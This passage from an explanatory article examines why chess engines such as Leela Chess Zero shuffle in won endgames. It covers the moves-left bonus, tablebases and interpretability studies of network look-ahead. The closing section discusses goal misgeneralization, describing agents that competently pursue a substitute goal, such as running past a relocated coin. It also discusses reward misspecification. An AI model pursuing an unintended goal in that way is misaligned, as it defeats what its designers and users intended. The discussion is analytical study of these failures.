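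E = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (2 + E)

E = 19

A perfectly trained head would predict 19 plies for a position that is one ply from mate. After a shuffling move it would predict 20, because Black has to move before White gets another chance to mate. After the mating move, no plies remain. The 19-ply estimate is far too long, but the head still ranks the mating move as the shorter win, which is enough for the search to prefer it.

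If Leela then starts to find the mate half the time, the average falls from 19 plies to 3. Better play shortens games, which brings the head's estimates closer to the distance to mate.

It is harder for the moves-left head to learn which of two positions is closer to mate when mate is further off. If one position is 9 plies from mate and another is 15, but Leela's games from both usually go on for about 60 plies, the 6-ply difference can easily get lost in the variation between games.

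### From a prediction to a bonus

The search adds the bonus to Q + U, the sum that decides which move each simulation follows. Let *M* be the estimated number of plies left. The calculation has three steps:

d = slope × (M before the move − M after it), limited to between −cap and +cap

r = (|Q| − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if |Q| is below the threshold

bonus = sign of Q × d × (k₀ + k₁r + k₂r²)

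The first step turns the time saved into a bonus on the same scale as Q. The second measures how decided the game is, from 0 at the threshold to 1 for a certain win or loss. The third scales the bonus accordingly and reverses its sign when Leela is losing.

Lc0's list of engine parameters has a setting for each constant:

| Setting | Current default | Role |
|---|---|---|
| MovesLeftThreshold | 0.80 | Q must be further from zero than this for the bonus to apply |
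| MovesLeftSlope | 0.0027 | Size of the effect per ply saved |
| MovesLeftMaxEffect | 0.0345 | The cap on slope × plies saved |
| MovesLeftConstantFactor (k₀) | 0 | A part of the effect that doesn't depend on Q |
| MovesLeftScaledFactor (k₁) | 1.65 | A part that grows with Q |
| MovesLeftQuadraticFactor (k₂) | −0.65 | A part that grows with the square of Q |

The list rounds everything to two decimal places, so it shows a slope of 0.00 and a cap of 0.03. The unrounded slope and cap in the table come from lczerolens, a Python library for working with Leela's networks. Leela Chess Zero's published settings for recent seasons of the Top Chess Engine Championship give the same slope.

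Now suppose Q is 0.95 and a move shortens the predicted game by 10 plies:

d = 0.0027 × 10 = 0.027, which is below the cap

r = (0.95 − 0.80) / 0.20 = 0.75

bonus = 0.027 × (1.65 × 0.75 − 0.65 × 0.75²) = 0.027 × 0.872 ≈ 0.0235

At a Q of 0.85, the same saving adds 0.010, and at 0.80 it adds nothing. At −0.95, the move would lose 0.0235, while one that made the game 10 plies longer would gain that much. In the search tree, a losing opponent therefore gets a bonus for holding out, so Leela's estimate of a win partly accounts for stubborn defence, as distance to mate does.

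An ordinary move brings the end of the game one ply closer just by being played, so nearly every sensible move gets a tiny bonus. The bonus affects the choice only when it differs between moves.

### Keeping the estimate up to date

The search computes M much as it computes Q. It starts with the network's prediction and averages in the predictions for positions further down the tree, adding to each the number of plies needed to reach it.

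A single proven result barely changes an average taken over many visits. If 50 visits to a position gave an average of 30 plies left, and the next visit proves that the game is already over there, the average drops only to 29.4. According to the release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms, version 0.26 fixed this by updating the positions above a proven result as if it had been known from the start, so the old guesses no longer affect the average.

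Version 0.26 also addressed a distortion caused by the defender's bad replies. Suppose Black has one reply that allows mate on the next move and another that holds out for 20 plies. Every visit to the first reply makes the win look shorter than it is. Once the search has proved that a reply loses, this version removes that reply's prior, so the search rarely visits it again unless the alternatives are equally bad.

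### How a small bonus changes the choice

In the previous section's example, the shuffling rook move A (prior 0.6) and the mating move B (prior 0.4) both had a Q of 0.99, so A got 60% of the visits however long the search ran.

Suppose the head now predicts a game 10 plies shorter after B than after A. At a Q of 0.99, this gives B an advantage of about 0.0265. With the exploration constant c again set to 2, the visits divide roughly as follows:

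| Simulations | A and B without the bonus | A and B with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 and 40 | 57 and 43 |
| 1,000 | 600 and 400 | 495 and 505 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 and 4,000 | 3,100 and 6,900 |

B takes the lead after about 900 simulations. The bonus stays the same size as the search goes on, while the priors' influence shrinks. A longer search therefore helps now, where previously it made no difference.

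The search takes longer to favor the shorter win when it saves fewer moves. A mate in 3 is only 4 plies shorter than a mate in 5, which is worth about 0.0106 here even if the head predicts both lengths exactly. B would then need about 5,700 simulations to overtake A. The head is better at keeping Leela from playing aimlessly than at picking the faster of two short mates, where a proven mate score is more useful.

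### Why the bonus is small and often off

A bonus of 0.0235 is worth about 1.2 percentage points of expected score, since Q runs from −1 to +1. Leela might therefore choose a move with a Q of 0.93 over one with a Q of 0.95 if it saved 10 plies. That trade-off is reasonable if the difference in Q is only noise, but bad if the faster move really is riskier.

Because the bonus and penalty are capped, they can separate two moves by at most 0.069, or about 3.5 percentage points. That is too little for a move the search correctly values as a draw to overtake a winning move by ending the game quickly.

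The cap also gives the same bonus to every move that shortens the game by more than about 13 plies. Moves that shorten it by 20 and 40 plies can therefore tie again, though either is much better than shuffling.

In an unclear position, a shorter game isn't obviously a good thing. The head predicts when the game will end but not who will win it, and the quickest finish may be a repetition or a successful attack by the opponent. With the threshold at 0.80, the bonus stays off until Leela's expected score is above 90%. (A position with an 80% chance of a win and a 20% chance of a draw is right on the line.)

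Without a threshold, the bonus would change direction whenever Q crossed zero, favoring a shorter game at +0.01 and a longer one at −0.01. Scaling the bonus by Q keeps it small when Q is near zero, which is a good reason to leave the constant factor at 0.

### When the estimate is wrong

The search applies the bonus even when the head's prediction is wrong. If the head mistakenly predicts that a shuffling move leads to a game 10 plies shorter than a useful move does, the shuffling move gets the extra 0.0235. If the head repeats this error each time the position recurs, the bonus can keep Leela in a loop.

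Draws may also cause trouble, because the training target is the number of plies left in the game, whatever the result. Suppose White is winning but the fifty-move count is at 90 plies. If White keeps shuffling, the game will soon end in a draw, so the head may predict few plies left. A pawn move would reset the count and preserve the win, but it would also allow a much longer game, so it looks worse when judged by length alone.

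The value should correct this, because Q falls by far more than the bonus can add if the search finds that shuffling leads to a draw. But a network may not lower its value until the limit is very close. A small cap on the bonus gives some protection when the value and the moves-left estimate are both wrong.

### From strong settings to weak ones

Networks with the moves-left head existed before the release that supported it. On April 18, 2020, Kiudee pointed other users in *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?* to network 712574, a small test network that already had the head.

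Version 0.25 let users switch on the bonus. Version 0.26, later in 2020, came with a network that included the head, but the default threshold was 1.0. Since |Q| can't exceed 1, the bonus never applied unless the user lowered the threshold. The same version added an option to display the moves-left estimate, converted from plies to full moves.

Users who did switch it on were advised to use much stronger settings than today's. *The new MLH settings*, a forum thread asking a chess website to adopt the feature, recommends a slope of 0.015, a cap of 0.15 and a threshold of 0.3, with an effect that grows with the square of Q. Leela's own team also started with a strong bonus when it first used the feature in the Top Chess Engine Championship, in the season 18 final in 2020, and then reduced it.

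The last two columns show what a move earns for saving 10 plies:

| Settings | Slope | Cap | Threshold | Bonus at Q = 0.95 | Bonus at Q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum recommendation | 0.015 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.135 | 0.038 |
| Season 18 final | 0.007 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.035 |
| Season 19 and 20 finals | 0.004 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.020 |
| Seasons 24 to 26 | 0.0027 | 0.0345 | 0.8 | 0.024 | 0 |

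The forum's settings gave almost six times the current bonus in a won position. They also gave a substantial bonus at a Q of 0.5, where the game is far from decided.

The decline was uneven. In season 21, Leela played its qualifying division with a slope of 0.0088 and a cap of 0.1, and the team then cut them to 0.002 and 0.02 for the final. The published settings don't include reasons, but the changes suggest the team had trouble finding the right strength.

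Version 0.28 introduced new defaults for the moves-left head in 2021. In 2023, version 0.30 raised the default threshold from 0 to 0.8 and made the effect grow gradually from zero at the threshold. Before that, the threshold simply switched the effect on or off. With today's other settings, an on-off threshold of 0.80 would give a move that shortened the game by 10 plies no bonus at a Q of 0.79 and a bonus of about 0.025 at 0.81, so a trivial change in the evaluation could decide whether Leela preferred the shorter win.

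The release notes for version 0.32, the newest release listed on Ecosyste.ms, mention no further change to the bonus. They describe a reorganised program that lets users choose between several kinds of search, two of which matter for play without a search tree.

### Less shuffling, but not clearly more strength

Users generally thought the head helped. The forum thread that recommended the strong settings describes Leela as going "for the kill" with them, instead of treating all winning moves alike. Brian Richardson was more measured in a September 2021 reply to Hamster in *Lc0 Game Length*, writing that the head didn't appear to add playing strength but did tend to reduce the trolling Leela was known for in endgames.

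These are impressions. Neither thread reports how many won games Leela drew with and without the bonus, or how many moves it took to win. In the *KataGo* discussion started by Smith (2021), one participant complained that the Leela project lacked the metrics and experiments to tell whether the head had helped.

Championship results can't isolate the effect of the moves-left bonus. Leela beat Stockfish in the season 17 final without the bonus and lost the season 18 final 46½–53½ with it, but Leela's network, the hardware and Stockfish had all changed between the two matches. Within season 18, Leela played its division without the bonus and the final with it, but against different opponents.

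The endgame tests by Haque and colleagues don't settle the matter either. Their strong network had the head, but they ran version 0.27 with nearly all settings at their defaults. Leela's season 20 settings, for a development build of that version, changed the threshold from its default to 0. The bonus was therefore probably off in the endgame tests and probably did not contribute to the strong network's very low error rate.

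If Leela was already winning most of its won endgames by 2020, the moves-left head could plausibly have reduced shuffling without measurably improving its strength. Any rating gain could come only from the few games that shuffling had turned into draws, and detecting it would take a very long match.

The move towards weaker settings is consistent with this, since the team would have had a reason to keep a strong preference for short wins if it had gained many points. But the evidence is only indirect, because newer networks may also have needed less help.

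### Does the head help when Leela plays from its policy alone?

The moves-left head gives no direct help when Leela plays without search, because the bonus is added during the search. An engine that plays the move with the highest policy probability, as version 0.32 does in "policyhead" mode, never calculates it. The "valuehead" mode plays the move with the best value instead, and the release notes don't mention a moves-left bonus for it.

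The policy could still benefit through training, as the developers hoped in 2020. It learns to match the search's visits, so using the bonus in training games would shift the visits, and then the next policy, towards the faster win.

In the rook example, suppose each search runs 800 simulations, each new policy copies the visit shares exactly, and the faster move keeps its 10-ply advantage. The shuffling move's share then falls from 60% to 51% after one round of training, 42% after two and 33% after three. The policy now favours the faster win without any search. Real training is much noisier, and none of the published accounts reports how much shuffling the policy learned to avoid this way.

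The moves-left head might also help independently of the search, by improving the policy. The two share most of the network, so training the head to predict the length of the game might improve the features both use. Smith argued that a network learns faster when it is trained to predict more than the result, pointing to KataGo, a Go program that also predicts who will own each of the board's 361 points. Another participant in the discussion agreed that extra targets can speed up learning but warned that they can also harm overall performance. Leela's developers have published no comparison between otherwise identical networks with and without the head.

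An engine can also use the moves-left head without a deep search by evaluating the position after each legal move. For each position, it calculates a bonus from the predicted number of plies left, adds it to the value, and plays the move with the highest total. lczerolens includes a moves-left term for choosing moves from a network's outputs. The bonus breaks ties immediately here because it doesn't have to overcome the priors through hundreds of visits. DeepMind's transformer already evaluates every legal move, but it doesn't predict the length of the game, so it can't calculate this bonus.

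## What else can make an engine finish a won game?

The moves-left head estimates how long a game will last. Other remedies give the engine an exact distance, a rough sign of progress or a better move to copy. They act at different stages, from the training labels to the final choice of move.

| Remedy | Information it restores | Where it acts | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven mates | Length of each mate found | Search and final choice | No help until the search finds a mate |
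| Tablebase of results | Which moves win | Search and final choice | Winning moves still tie |
| Tablebase of distances | Plies to a capture, pawn move or mate | Final choice | Seven pieces at most, and odd-looking play |
| Conventional engine for the ending | Mate scores | Replaces the search | Gives up the network's judgement |
| Bonus for pawn moves or material | A rough sign of progress | Search | Sometimes rewards the wrong move |
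| Copying Stockfish's chosen move | A good move, but not its distance | Training labels | Depends on accurate copying |
| Labels for mate distance | Distance to mate | Training labels and final choice | Untested |

### Mates that the search has proved

Some positions in Leela's search tree are checkmates, so their value is certain. *Certainty propagation* passes these certain results up the tree. *Porting certainty propagation to new codebase. Notes and Outline* (Videodr0me, 2018) describes two rules. A position is a proven win if at least one move leads to a proven win for the player making it. If every move leads to a proven result, the position takes the best of those results.

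Suppose White has a king on c1 and a rook on c4, Black's king is on a2, and White is to move. After rook to c3, Black's only move is king to a1, and White then mates with rook to a3. The mate proves that White wins once Black's king is on a1, and because that move was forced, rook to c3 is also a proven win.

Leela could find a mate and then play a different move because it had more visits. Videodr0me recommended always playing a proven win, however few visits it had. Leela's developers adopted the idea in stages, according to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms. Sticky endgames, a basic form of certainty propagation, became the default in version 0.21.2, except in training games. After version 0.22, Leela always played a checkmate if it found one. Since version 0.25, it has also preferred shorter proven mates to longer ones.

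This preference prevents shuffling even if the proven mate isn't the fastest. After Leela plays the first move of a proven mate in 4, its tree contains a proven mate in at most 3. If Leela keeps that part of the tree and follows the shortest proven mate on each turn, it has to finish.

A proof of mate has to cover every defence. If Black always has four replies and the search tries only the right moves for White, it needs 41 positions to prove a mate in 3, 681 for a mate in 5 and about 44,000 for a mate in 8. A real search needs more because it also tries wrong moves. Videodr0me reported that the method sometimes found mates in 8 or 9 and gained about 10 rating points in self-play without tablebases.

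### Tablebases need a distance as well as a result

An endgame table that stores only results rates all winning moves equally. Ronald de Man, who created the Syzygy tables, gives an example in *How texel probes endgame tablebases*, writing as syzygy. With rook and two pawns against rook, almost every move wins, including rook moves that make no progress. Such a table helps an engine get into a won ending, but doesn't help it find mate.

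Distance to zeroing breaks most of these ties. An engine that always picks a winning move with the lowest distance reaches a capture, a pawn move or mate before the fifty-move rule applies. After a capture or pawn move, it does the same from the new position. Captures and pawn moves eventually run out, so the engine has to give mate.

Play that follows the distance tables can look strange, because a capture by the losing side also resets the fifty-move count. With queen, bishop and knight against a lone king, White's quickest reset may be to force Black to take the queen. White still wins, but must mate with only the bishop and knight. For this reason, according to syzygy, Stockfish normally let its search choose the move and used the tables only to rule out moves that would miss the fifty-move limit. If a position had repeated since the last capture or pawn move, Stockfish played only moves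 with the shortest distance to the next reset.

Applying that stricter rule only in the repeated position isn't enough. In the forum thread *Syzygy and draw by repetition*, jdart, syzygy and Michel discuss a fix to jdart's engine, Arasan. Suppose the engine repeats a position with a distance of 25, then makes progress until the distance is 21. If its search then picks a poor move that raises the distance to 27, the only winning route may lead back through the position at 25, and reaching it a third time would allow a draw. Michel suggested excluding any move that raises the distance above that of the repeated position.

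Leela had similar trouble after it gained distance tables in version 0.18. Version 0.18.1 fixed a bug that could make it draw a won position by repetition. A user in *Lc0 19.1 Cuda* had both kinds of table installed but still saw Leela shuffle and give away material, although it mostly won just in time.

For version 0.20.2, the developers made Leela act as if a position had already repeated, so that it favoured winning moves with the lowest distance. Lc0's current SyzygyFastPlay option also limits the network to these moves, but is off by default. According to the option's description, the resulting play is faster but "not necessarily optimal".

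The full seven-piece set takes up 18.4 terabytes, according to revoof. Distance-to-mate tables would make the play look more natural, but a contributor to *My troubles with MultiPV and Syzygy in Stockfish 7* points out that ordinary ones ignore the fifty-move rule. Tables that accounted for the rule would probably be far too big for a typical solid-state drive, even with only six pieces.

### Another engine, or a small bonus

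A conventional engine can take over before the position has few enough pieces for a tablebase. In the 2020 discussion started by the user 123, Dietrich Kappe reported that once nine pieces remained, the engine Scorpio switched to an alpha-beta search, which selects shorter mates over longer ones. DeepMind's transformer used Stockfish similarly, but only to choose among the network's best moves.

An engine can switch to a second network for the ending. Kappe wrote that Scorpio had also used a version of the Ender network once 14 pieces remained. A specialised network may judge endings better, but if it predicts only the result, it isn't trained to favour shorter wins.

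A program that runs both engines throughout the game has to choose which to trust. Jack Lo tested Goratschin, which combines Leela and Stockfish, on 21 positions that Stockfish could solve and Leela couldn't. It solved 17 with its default settings and 20 after tuning, but the choice of positions favoured the combination. Another user, glbchess64, objected that when the two engines disagree in a game, it may take ten more moves to find out which was right.

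A bonus for pawn moves or extra material is much simpler. Kappe added one to an early version of Leela and described the results as "semi-pleasing". Pawn moves are a useful sign of progress because they can't be undone and each one resets the fifty-move count. A pawn can move at most six times, so an engine can't keep making pawn moves forever.

The bonus can also reward a pawn move that throws away the win, and it has no effect in an ending such as king and rook against king. According to glbchess64, earlier attempts to make Leela's endgames look better had made the engine weaker.

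### Better labels for an engine without search

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the need for Stockfish during play. Their model lists legal moves and puts each move's win percentage into one of 64 bins. The bins are twice as wide as those in DeepMind's earlier transformer, so any lead of more than about 11 pawns falls in the top bin.

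The researchers therefore also trained the model to name Stockfish's chosen move after listing the values. The earlier behavioural cloning took its labels from win percentages, which scored all mates the same, whereas Stockfish's own choice can reflect how long a mate takes. The model still never learns the length itself. Schultz and colleagues write that this training lets the model finish games without an outside engine.

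They also trained a version that wrote out a short search before choosing a move. Its search data didn't teach it to find the quickest win, and it sometimes moved pieces aimlessly in won positions. The researchers stopped its test games once either side was at least 1,200 centipawns ahead. The two versions differed in other ways too, but the example suggests that even an engine that has learned to search may need something else to make it finish won games.

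In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained Leela's BT4 network further through self-play without search, and made its choices less random when the result was almost certain. In one position, only one of 24 legal moves gave mate. The original network gave that move a probability of 68.7% and gave 26.6% to a rook check that didn't mate. The adjustment raised the mating move to nearly 100%.

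This adjustment helps when the network's top-ranked move makes progress, but it makes shuffling more likely when that move only shuffles pieces. The training reward still depended only on winning, drawing or losing, so a faster win received no extra reward.

A more direct remedy would be to label positions with their distance to mate. A brief search found no searchless or language-model chess work from 2024 to 2026 that does this, so the proposal remains untested. The networks in *Chessformer* (2026), for example, predict only the game's result and the move.

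One option is to discount the label for each ply of delay, which would give:

| | Discount of 0.99 | Discount of 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Mate in 3 | 0.9510 | 0.9950 |
| Mate in 5 | 0.9135 | 0.9910 |
| Difference | 0.0375 | 0.0040 |
| Difference in bins of 1/128 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Lead with the same label as mate in 5 | 6.4 pawns | 12.8 pawns |

At 0.99, each mate length up to 40 moves gets its own bin. At 0.999, mates in 1 to 4 share the top bin and mates in 5 to 8 share the next, so a mate in 3 and a mate in 5 are in different bins only because a boundary happens to fall between them.

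The last row shows a problem with discounting only the mates. At 0.99, a mate in 5 has a lower label than an ordinary lead of seven pawns, so the engine might pass up the mate to win more material. Discounting every label would avoid this, but Stockfish reports the length of a win only when it has found a mate.

Adding separate classes for mate in 1, mate in 2 and so on to the 128 bins would preserve the distance to mate without lowering a mate's value. The engine could first compare the moves' chances of winning, then choose the shortest predicted mate among moves with nearly equal chances. Ruoss and colleagues replaced the mate lengths with 100%, so someone would need to recover the original scores or run Stockfish again on those positions to get the lengths.

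The network would also have to recognise the distances without search. In tests by Miłosz and colleagues, the original BT4 network solved 99.9% of mates in 1, 92.6% of mates in 3 and 58.0% of mates in 5. The network had to produce a mating line in those tests, not predict its length, but the results suggest that labels for long mates would be much harder to learn.

Mate labels also wouldn't separate the large leads that share the top bin, so a searchless engine might need finer labels for those too.

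### Why slack moves are safer in Go

Go programs that maximise their chance of winning may also play *slack* moves, which give points away, when they are far ahead. Go players place stones to surround territory, and the higher score wins. These programs treat a half-point win the same as a 50-point win, so they gain nothing from a larger margin. Smith compares this to Leela's trolling.

KataGo gives some weight to the score as well as the result. Smith describes its utility, the number it tries to maximise, roughly as:

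utility = sign of the result + 0.1 × arctan(final margin)

Smith warns that this formula isn't the exact one. It values a 5-point win at about 1.137 and a 73-point win at about 1.156, so KataGo gains slightly by keeping the larger lead. The score term can't exceed about 0.157, while turning a win into a loss lowers the value by more than 2. KataGo therefore has little to gain by risking a win for extra points.

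A chess player who never gives mate gets only a draw, however large the advantage was. A Go program doesn't have to deliver anything like checkmate, so slack moves rarely lose it the game. Stones stay where they are unless captured, and the game ends with a count. A program that is 20 points ahead and loses 3 with a slack move is still 17 ahead. The danger is that it has misjudged the score and gives away more than its lead.

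Chess also has no score that tracks winning as closely as territory does in Go. Deep Blender, another user in the discussion, pointed out that a larger territory never lowers a Go player's chance of winning, whereas a chess player can lose despite having more material. Smith suggested rewarding a chess engine for having extra material when it gives mate. That might discourage Leela from giving pieces away, but it could also encourage it to promote more pawns before mating, which would delay the win and create more chances for stalemate.

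Smith also suggested valuing a mate on move 20 more than one on move 197, which would reward finishing directly. Deep Blender thought this might help a network discover tactics during training, but warned that it wouldn't be worth much if it reduced the chance of winning.

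## Is this a failure of ability, of the training target or of the learned goal?

Labels that record the distance to mate would help only if the lack of that information causes the failure to finish won games. The networks may instead be unable to look far enough ahead to find a mate, or training may have given them a goal other than checkmate.

### Can the networks look ahead?

Some chess networks compute future moves even without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Erik Jenner and colleagues, examines a Leela transformer with 15 layers, or successive stages of calculation. The researchers selected about 22,500 hard puzzles that this network solved and a much smaller network did not. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White mates with a rook on h4.

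The researchers then trained a *probe*, a small model that is trained to predict one particular fact from a network's internal numbers. This probe predicted the square of White's second move from what the network had computed before White's first move. At its best it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Jenner and colleagues also interfered with the network's calculation. They replaced the numbers stored for the square of White's second move with numbers from a slightly altered position. On average, this reduced the network's preference for the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Replacing the numbers for any other square had a much smaller effect, except for the first move's square and the altered square itself.

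*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of the fifth and seventh plies in the same network, although the seventh was only faintly readable. The network also seemed to consider more than one line. When two first moves were about equally good, interfering with the later part of one line often made the network favour the other. Cruz could not tell whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

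Limited look-ahead may contribute to aimless play in long endings. A mate in 4 takes only seven plies, but the longest wins with king and rook against king take 31. A network that can't represent the whole mate needs some other sign of progress, such as how close the enemy king is to the edge of the board. Limited look-ahead is a poor explanation for the game in which DeepMind's engine passed over a mate in 3 for a mate in 5, because the longer mate should have been harder to find.

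All of this evidence comes from Leela. Jenner and colleagues suggest that DeepMind's network may also look ahead, since it is similar in design and strength, but they did not test this. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed DeepMind's largest network, but they looked for strategic concepts such as control of the centre and left out patterns specific to endgames.

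Ruoss and colleagues compared small networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. The 2-layer network solved 54.7% of puzzles and the 16-layer network solved 81.3%. This is an indirect clue that the deeper network may work through several moves in sequence, which would benefit from extra layers, but so would many other calculations.

### When a network finds a mate and plays something else

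A network can find a move through internal look-ahead and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the Leela transformer would have chosen if its calculation had stopped at each layer. In some puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but not at the final one. They call these *forgotten puzzles* and collected 8,648 of them. About 46% ended in checkmate, and roughly half of those were mates in two.

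The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described still worked in these puzzles, but the late layers increasingly favored safe moves over attacking ones. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the internal numbers to weaken this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

Leela's BT4 network ranked a pawn capture above an immediate mate for a similar reason. Lin and colleagues found that the network gave too much weight to defence. When they removed a white pawn that had nothing to do with the mate, the mating move's probability rose from 28.8% to 91.7%.

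These are failures of the network, not of its training target. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles to see what targets it would have produced for the network. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, so a network that reproduced its training target perfectly would have solved nearly all the puzzles.

But each forgotten puzzle has one clearly best move, whereas an engine shuffles when many moves win, so these puzzles are not examples of shuffling. A bias toward quiet moves might also make Leela shuffle when it could win by sacrificing a piece, but that is a conjecture. The bias is unlikely to cause shuffling in the simplest endings, because a lone king poses hardly any threat.

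A network that gets better at tactics doesn't necessarily win more games. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of BT4 on puzzles alone. It improved at tactics more than any other version in their study, yet lost about 260 rating points. They also write that the original network converts decided positions well, which is evidence against a general lack of ability.

### Why seeing the mate on every move is not enough

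Suppose a network could detect every mate within seven plies without error, but its training labels scored all of them at 100%. It has a mate in 3 and a mate in 4, and it starts the mate in 4. After Black's reply it has a mate in 3, but it may also have a different mate in 4, and it could choose that one because both score 100%. It could keep starting mates in 4 until the draw rules ended the game, despite detecting a forced mate on every turn.

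Look-ahead helps the network evaluate one move, but none of it carries over to the next move. Even if DeepMind's network represented the length of a mate internally, that length could affect its choice of move only by changing the predicted win percentage, and the labels train the network to predict the same percentage for every mate.

### Would perfect learning solve the problem?

The test that Sandmann and colleagues applied to forgotten puzzles also works for the other failures. If a network would still fail after learning its labels perfectly, the failure is not caused by an inability to learn them.

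Ruoss and colleagues report that DeepMind's network predicts its labels quite accurately on new positions. Memorization can't explain its puzzle results, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. But its predictions are not perfect, and in their tournament it finished 412 rating points behind the version of Stockfish that had produced the labels. Better learning might close some of that gap, but it would not stop the network from dithering in won positions, because even a network that predicted the labels perfectly would give all forced mates the same value.

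| Failure | Would perfect learning of the same labels cure it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's network overrides a mate it has found | Yes, nearly always | Accuracy in the network |
| DeepMind's network can't rank forced mates | No | Distance to mate in the labels |
| Leela shuffles without the moves-left bonus | No | A reason for the search to prefer shorter wins |
| DeepMind's network can't recognise a third repetition | No | Earlier positions in the input |

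The answer in the first row is a published finding. The others are inferred from how the engines work, and nobody has trained a perfect network to check them. The inference is safest for DeepMind's tied mates, because their labels are identical by construction.

The problem in the last row needs a different remedy from the two above it. Better labels can't supply the game history that a FEN leaves out. Adding that history to the input wouldn't break the tie between two mates, and Leela shuffled even though its network already received earlier positions.

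The transformer that Mészáros and colleagues trained to copy Stockfish's moves still drew many games by repetition. Its labels also came from win percentages that gave all mates the same value, so they didn't reflect the distance to mate. The network didn't see earlier positions either, so we can't tell from its draws which omission mattered more.

### What the copied number leaves out

When Stockfish finds a mate in 5, its search produces a nine-ply line and the number of moves to mate. The training label records only that the move wins. The network can learn a lot from such labels about which positions are winning, but the labels don't include how Stockfish would finish the game. Adding the number of moves to mate, even without the line, would be enough to make play consistent if the network learned to predict it accurately, because the network could then choose the move with the shortest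 mate each turn without remembering a plan.

A win percentage of 100% is also a forecast that the winning side will win if it keeps playing well. Stockfish can carry out the win because it can search for the next move of the mate when it needs it. The transformer learns to reproduce Stockfish's win percentages, but not the search that finds the winning moves.

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a large transformer can learn a remarkably good, though imperfect, approximation of Stockfish's search-based algorithm. This conclusion fairly describes how well the network evaluates positions. It applies less well to won endings, where even a perfect copy of Stockfish's evaluations would not play like Stockfish.

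### Is this goal misgeneralization?

The term *goal misgeneralization* has a narrower meaning than learning the wrong goal, which is what an engine might seem to have done when it keeps its win percentage high without giving mate. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco and colleagues, defines the term for agents that learn from rewards. Such an agent keeps its abilities in conditions that differ from its training, "yet pursues the wrong goal". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), drawing on Langosco and colleagues and on Shah and colleagues, describes behaviour that "competently advances a high-level goal, but not the intended one". An agent that acts incompetently in the new conditions has instead failed to carry over its abilities.

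Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a coin that, in training, always lies at the right-hand end of the level. If the coin is then moved, the agent skilfully runs past it to the right-hand end. The reward was correct, but the agent learned a substitute goal that happened to match it in training. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) gives two possible causes: training conditions that are too uniform, or a substitute goal that correlates with the intended one in training but not later.

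The term arguably applies to DeepMind's engine because a high win percentage is such a substitute. In the human games behind the training data, a player with a win percentage near 100% usually went on to win. The engine can hold the percentage there for many moves, which takes skill, and still not win. The conditions also differ from those in training, because the engine has to continue from positions that its own aimless moves have produced. Miłosz and colleagues describe a similar shift for Leela's network, which learned from games played with search and reaches different positions when it plays without search.

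The case against calling this goal misgeneralization is stronger. In the coin example, the reward favoured the right goal and the agent learned another. DeepMind's labels never favoured a faster mate, and the researchers wrote the rule that picks the move with the highest win percentage. The failure also doesn't depend on a change in conditions after training, because mates of different lengths get the same label in the training data too. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* distinguishes goal misgeneralization from *reward misspecification*, in which the designers reward the wrong thing. DeepMind's engine is much closer to reward misspecification, although its network learned from labels, not rewards.

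Leela did learn from rewards, so the definition applies to it more directly, but its shuffling doesn't fit. A win after thirty moves of shuffling is still what training rewarded, even if users dislike the game. When shuffling turns a win into a draw, Leela has failed by the standard of its own training, and nothing suggests that it was competently pursuing some other result.

The forgotten puzzles come closer to the definition. Sandmann and colleagues think that the preference for safe moves is sensible in ordinary games but causes mistakes when it carries over to unusual positions. That resembles running to the right-hand end of the level. But in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own estimate of the chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. A bias in how the network picks moves fits this better than a different goal does.

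The diagnosis affects what to try next. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that an agent with the wrong goal can do more harm as it gets better at planning. In the earlier example of two tied rook moves, a longer search neither improved nor worsened Leela's choice, but a small bonus for shorter games changed it.
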